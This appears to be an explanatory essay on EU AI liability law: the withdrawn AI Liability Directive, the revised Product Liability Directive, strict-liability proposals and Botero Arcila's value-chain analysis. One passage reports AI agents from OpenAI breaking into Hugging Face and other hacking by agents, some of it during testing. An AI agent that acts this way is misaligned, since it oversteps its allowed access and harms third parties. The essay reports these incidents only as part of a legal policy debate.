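This defence is probably narrower than she suggests. A law that demands effective oversight doesn't force a carmaker to hand over control a second before a crash. The official standards are also voluntary, since a provider can show compliance in other ways. But even if the defence fails, a weak standard could weaken victims' claims, because it is hard to argue that a product that meets the standard is defective, as in the Gauss example.

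### Violations without provable damage

Unlike the revised PLD, the AILD would have covered damage from discrimination where national law compensates it. Wachter's (2024) criticism that the EU's liability rules focus on material harm and ignore harms such as bias therefore applies more to the revised PLD than to the AILD. Still, a claimant under the AILD would have had to prove damage as well as a violation of rights.

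The EU's Court of Justice explained the difference in May 2023, in *UI v. Österreichische Post*, a case about data protection. The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies so it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man, who had not consented to this use of his data, had a strong affinity with a certain party. He was offended, and said he felt great upset, a loss of confidence and a sense of exposure. He asked for an injunction and €1,000.

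The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and a causal link. One reason was that the GDPR's other remedies, such as complaints to a regulator and fines, don't depend on damage. But the court rejected any minimum level of seriousness for the damage, and left the Austrian courts to decide whether the man's feelings were enough.

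Later rulings have kept this requirement but made it easier to satisfy. In December 2023, the court held in a case about a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency that fear of future misuse can count as damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* in September 2025, it accepted that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count if the claimant proves them and their consequences. These cases concern the GDPR. For other rights, the rules on non-material damage still depend partly on national law, and the sums can be small. Botero Arcila mentions a 2014 case in which a Barcelona appeal court awarded €8,000 to a person who had asked Google for more than €2 million.

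Botero Arcila's main example of AI violating fundamental rights is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the main obstacle for victims was a lack of evidence rather than a lack of damage. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Many had to repay large sums, some lost property, and the authorities took thousands of children into care. The AILD might not have helped the families get evidence, because civil servants reviewed the claims the system had flagged, which brings the case close to the Recital 15 exclusion. Administrative courts upheld the strict rules for years, apparently without noticing how many of the cases involved dual nationals.

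Compensation came only after a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, when about 15,000 people received €30,000 each. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. A better example of a violation without damage would be a parent whom the system flagged for her dual nationality, but who kept her benefit after an extra check. She might have no damages to claim, but she would still have a reason to want the practice stopped.

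To protect these victims, Botero Arcila proposes extending the AILD's disclosure rules and presumptions to anti-discrimination law and other laws that protect fundamental rights. Victims could then use them to seek an injunction or a declaration that the practice was unlawful, without proving damage.

Under anti-discrimination law, if a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to show that none occurred. But Hacker points out that many claimants can't gather even those initial facts. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information, although a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose it against the employer. Court-ordered disclosure would therefore help such claimants, but if they first had to meet the AILD's plausibility test, many might lack the facts to do so.

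### Would strict liability work better?

Botero Arcila would repair the Commission's system by widening access to evidence, while Hacker wants to replace the two directives with a single EU regulation. It would impose strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. In 2020, the European Parliament had called for strict liability for high-risk AI and a reversed burden of proof on fault for other systems.

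Hacker makes an exception for systems such as credit scoring, which are bound to disadvantage some people because their purpose is to rank and reject them. For these, he would have courts presume both causation and a defect or fault unless the defendant proved otherwise. Similar presumptions would apply to small companies and to AI that is not high-risk.

One of Hacker's examples illustrates the case for strict liability. A driving system reduces accidents by 90 per cent but in rare cases mistakes a lorry for a bridge, an error he attributes to Tesla's Autopilot in a fatal 2016 crash. If liability depends on a defect, the court has to decide whether such a rare error makes a generally safer product defective. Hacker would judge the system by its overall performance and by whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the error, so the victim might lose. Under strict liability,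 the victim would be paid without that inquiry, and the court would not need to decide how much care was enough.

Botero Arcila treats the choice as a political one and sets out several objections to strict liability. One is that it could discourage companies from developing or using AI that reduces harm overall, because they would pay for the remaining accidents without being rewarded for those they prevented. This is less of a concern if, for example, a carmaker can raise its prices and its customers pay less for insurance in return.

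Liability is harder to assign for partly automated systems. The owner of a partly automated car decides when and where to use it, the manufacturer's software makes many of the driving decisions, and the driver is supposed to stay alert. If the owner were always liable, the law would make someone pay who may have had little control, but always holding the manufacturer liable would give drivers and deployers less reason to be careful. Courts could reduce a careless driver's compensation, but they would again have to decide what a person can reasonably do in the second before a crash.

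Strict liability would also not help the parent who was flagged but kept her benefit, because it still requires damage. It would probably not help the applicant rejected by a screening tool either. Hiring tools exist to rank and reject people, so under Hacker's scheme the applicant would have to rely on presumptions, which the employer could rebut.

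## How was the work received, and what happened to the directives?

The Commission decided to drop the AILD while Parliament was still working on it. In its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, the Commission listed the proposal among its planned withdrawals, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

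At first the decision looked reversible. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said the Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, showed that they would do serious work on it. He explained that some proposals on the list had been stuck for many years (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*).

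That explanation fits other proposals better than the AILD. The European Commission eventually withdrew the AILD in the same notice as a tax proposal from 2011, but in February 2025 it was less than two and a half years old. Lawmakers had deliberately set it aside until they finished the AI Act. The Commission sent them an updated text in July 2024, and Parliament planned a final vote for February 2026.

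Parliament really was divided, though. In December 2024, members of its legal affairs committee disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules on AI liability at all. In May 2025, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

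Some people suspected American pressure. The February announcement came just after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that this may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. The disagreement in Parliament supports that view.

### Did victims still need the AILD?

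The technology industry argued that the revised PLD already dealt with the problem. The law firm Reed Smith agreed in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* that the updated directive and ordinary civil law should be enough. That view is reasonable for accidents like the Gauss crash, but much less convincing for the rejected job applicant, whom the revised PLD does not help. Consumer groups had supported the AILD, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had welcomed it because it filled gaps in the revised PLD.

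Supporters and opponents of the withdrawal both said they wanted to avoid rules that differ from country to country. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AILD would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician in charge of the proposal in Parliament, told Kroet that the withdrawal was a "strategic mistake" that would leave start-ups facing 27 national legal systems.

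The AILD would have added common rules on disclosure and causation. Virkkunen had a point that countries' laws would still have differed, because the directive would have kept each country's own conditions for fault and let countries be more generous to victims. But those differences exist without the directive too, so her objection is a better argument for a more uniform law than for no law.

Parliament's research service had already published a study by Hacker in September 2024. It assessed the European Commission's proposal and recommended replacing it with a regulation on liability for software. This would make the law more uniform because a regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly in every member state. The study also recommended that the rules cover general-purpose AI, and it discussed a mixture of fault and strict liability.

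The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had asked for stricter rules from the start. Its *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) proposes strict liability for high-risk systems and general-purpose AI, and fault liability with a reversed burden of proof for everything else. For example, if a car insurer used a discriminatory pricing model, which is not a high-risk system, the insurer would have had to prove that it was not at fault, whereas the AILD would still have required the customer to prove that it was.

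The Institute also wanted the law to specify which immaterial and societal harms it covered. It argued that liability would make companies more careful before they released a product. *FLI AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* (Fernandez, 2023) makes the same point. The Institute's plan would extend strict liability to hiring tools, while Hacker's scheme would apply rebuttable presumptions to them.

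### Calls to bring the rules back

In the summer of 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Some of the reported incidents happened during testing, before release. Risto Uuk, who leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament saw the incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

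The disagreement came up in Parliament on 22 October, during a debate on global rules for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before.

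However, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, has pointed out that a fine can punish a company without giving the victim anything (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The two camps do not follow party lines exactly. Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, used the debate to propose an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

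Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why technology companies should not be liable for AI as a manufacturer is for a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The revised PLD already makes them liable in much the same way for injuries and damaged property. Van Sparrentak also wanted a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. The revised PLD does leave a gap there, because a producer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market, and only natural persons can claim compensation. A European company hacked by an experimental agent would therefore have to rely on national law.

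Reviving the 2022 text would not help such a company much. The AILD would have let businesses sue as well as individuals, but it offered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and an experimental agent would not normally be one. The company would have had to prove that the developer had contained its agent carelessly, without any new right to see how the test was set up. At most, a court might have presumed that this carelessness led to what the agent did. Covering these incidents requires a different law, as van Sparrentak recognised. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

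Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in the debate that the Commission had supported the AILD but met "a big reluctance by the Council". He said the AI Act and the revised PLD covered certain aspects of liability, a more modest claim than Kokalari's.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not proposed a replacement. The introduction to its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, mentions rogue AI agents hacking other systems. But the plans for AI in the programme's chapter on competitiveness are to promote the technology in industries such as health and transport and to fund chips and computing power, and they do not include a liability law.

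### Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla

Botero Arcila returned to the subject in spring 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it made the final decision. Mozilla commissioned her report, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, which deals with a difficulty her earlier study had only partly covered. An AI system often comes from an AI value chain, a series of firms that supply data, models, adaptations and finished applications. When the system causes harm, several of these firms may have made small mistakes, and it may be unclear what each should have done. Botero Arcila calls this the "problem of many hands".

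Mozilla summarises her approach as three decisions for lawmakers:

1. Choose the liability regime, such as fault, product or strict liability.
2. Decide how the firms along the value chain should share the liability.
3. Decide whether and how to deal with the fact that companies know far more about their systems than claimants do.

The second decision matters to victims as well as companies. Suppose a court finds a software firm 70 per cent responsible for a loss of €100,000 and its customer 30 per cent, and the software firm has gone bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets €30,000. The revised PLD lets the victim claim the full amount from either company when several are liable for the same damage. The customer would then have to pay the full €100,000 and bear the risk of the software firm's bankruptcy.

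Botero Arcila proposes fault liability shared by the firms along the chain as a baseline. With fault liability alone, the victim would have to find out which firm made which mistake, so she adds better access to evidence and rules that ease the burden of proof or shift it to the companies. Mozilla expects this to encourage each firm to take care, since firms that do can avoid liability.

The Commission also chose to ease proof in the AILD. Shifting the burden would go further, because a company that could not show it had been careful would lose even if the victim had found no mistake. The Future of Life Institute proposed something similar for ordinary systems, but it wanted strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI. Botero Arcila instead starts from fault, but argues that courts and regulators should apply a stricter regime, such as product liability or strict liability, in some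 cases.

She also wants lawmakers to consider how liability would interact with any existing safety regulation. In the EU, the two are closely connected, because victims often depend on the records that the AI Act requires.

### What component suppliers can teach

Botero Arcila addressed who should pay in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Tort Law*. It shares its main title with the Mozilla report but draws on the law about companies that supply raw materials and components. American courts have long dealt with accidents in which one company made a part and another built it into a product. The supplier is generally liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product and this integration made the product defective. A company that sells sound screws is not liable just because another company used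 them in a badly designed ladder.

The article divides the making of an AI system into at least three stages: programming, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) and implementation. It proposes that courts consider several factors:

- how much expertise each firm has compared with the others;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the context in which the system is used;
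- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks; and
- how far each firm contributed to the harmful outcome.

A hypothetical hospital accident shows how these might work. A developer sells a general-purpose language model. A medical software firm fine-tunes it to suggest doses of medicine, using patient records that come only from adults. A hospital then uses the software on its children's ward, and a child receives an overdose.

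Most of the factors point to the medical software firm. It knew what the model was for, had the expertise to recognise that children need different doses, and could have found the problem with little effort by checking its data. The developer, which resembles the company that sold the screws, knew more about the model itself but may have had no reason to expect anyone to use it for children's medicine.

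The hospital's position depends on what the software firm told it. If the instructions clearly limited the software to adults, the hospital created the danger by ignoring them, and it should bear much or all of the loss. If the firm didn't mention age in the instructions, the hospital has a better defence, although its doctors might still have noticed that the dose was too high.

The developer could be liable if the records did include children but the model sometimes misplaced decimal points, and the developer knew this and told nobody. The software firm might have caught the error by testing, but the developer could have prevented it at the source, so a court would have reason to divide the loss between them.

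The child's family would need evidence to tell these versions apart, including the training records, the instructions and any earlier reports of errors. Under the revised PLD, they could ask a court to order disclosure from the software firm, and perhaps from the developer as the maker of a component. For a claim against the hospital, they would depend on national rules. Because the factors only help a judge who already has the facts, the third decision in the Mozilla report is as important as the second.

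### How others received her work

Botero Arcila's own work has drawn a smaller documented response than the directives did. The response is mostly favourable, but much of it comes from organisations connected with her.

Mozilla, which had commissioned the report, endorsed it as a contribution to the debate that remained open after the withdrawal. It argued that a well-designed liability regime could compensate victims and give businesses legal certainty. Mozilla had supported the AILD since 2022, so its endorsement shows that the report was useful to an existing campaign, but is not independent evidence that the argument is sound.

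Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Botero Arcila is a faculty associate, published a short notice quoting the report. The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, listed the report with Mozilla's summary. Neither the notice nor the listing assesses her proposals.

Press coverage linked the report directly to the Commission's decision. Table.Media's *AI liability* (2025), published on 1 April, presented the report as a call for robust regulation and noted that some critics said the withdrawal had left questions about the value chain unanswered.

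The *Journal of Tort Law* published her article first in a special issue on adapting tort law to new technologies, according to the contents list of the *Extended Reality Symposium*. The same issue contains an article on how private standards affect liability for autonomous vehicles, a question close to the one she raised with the Gauss example.
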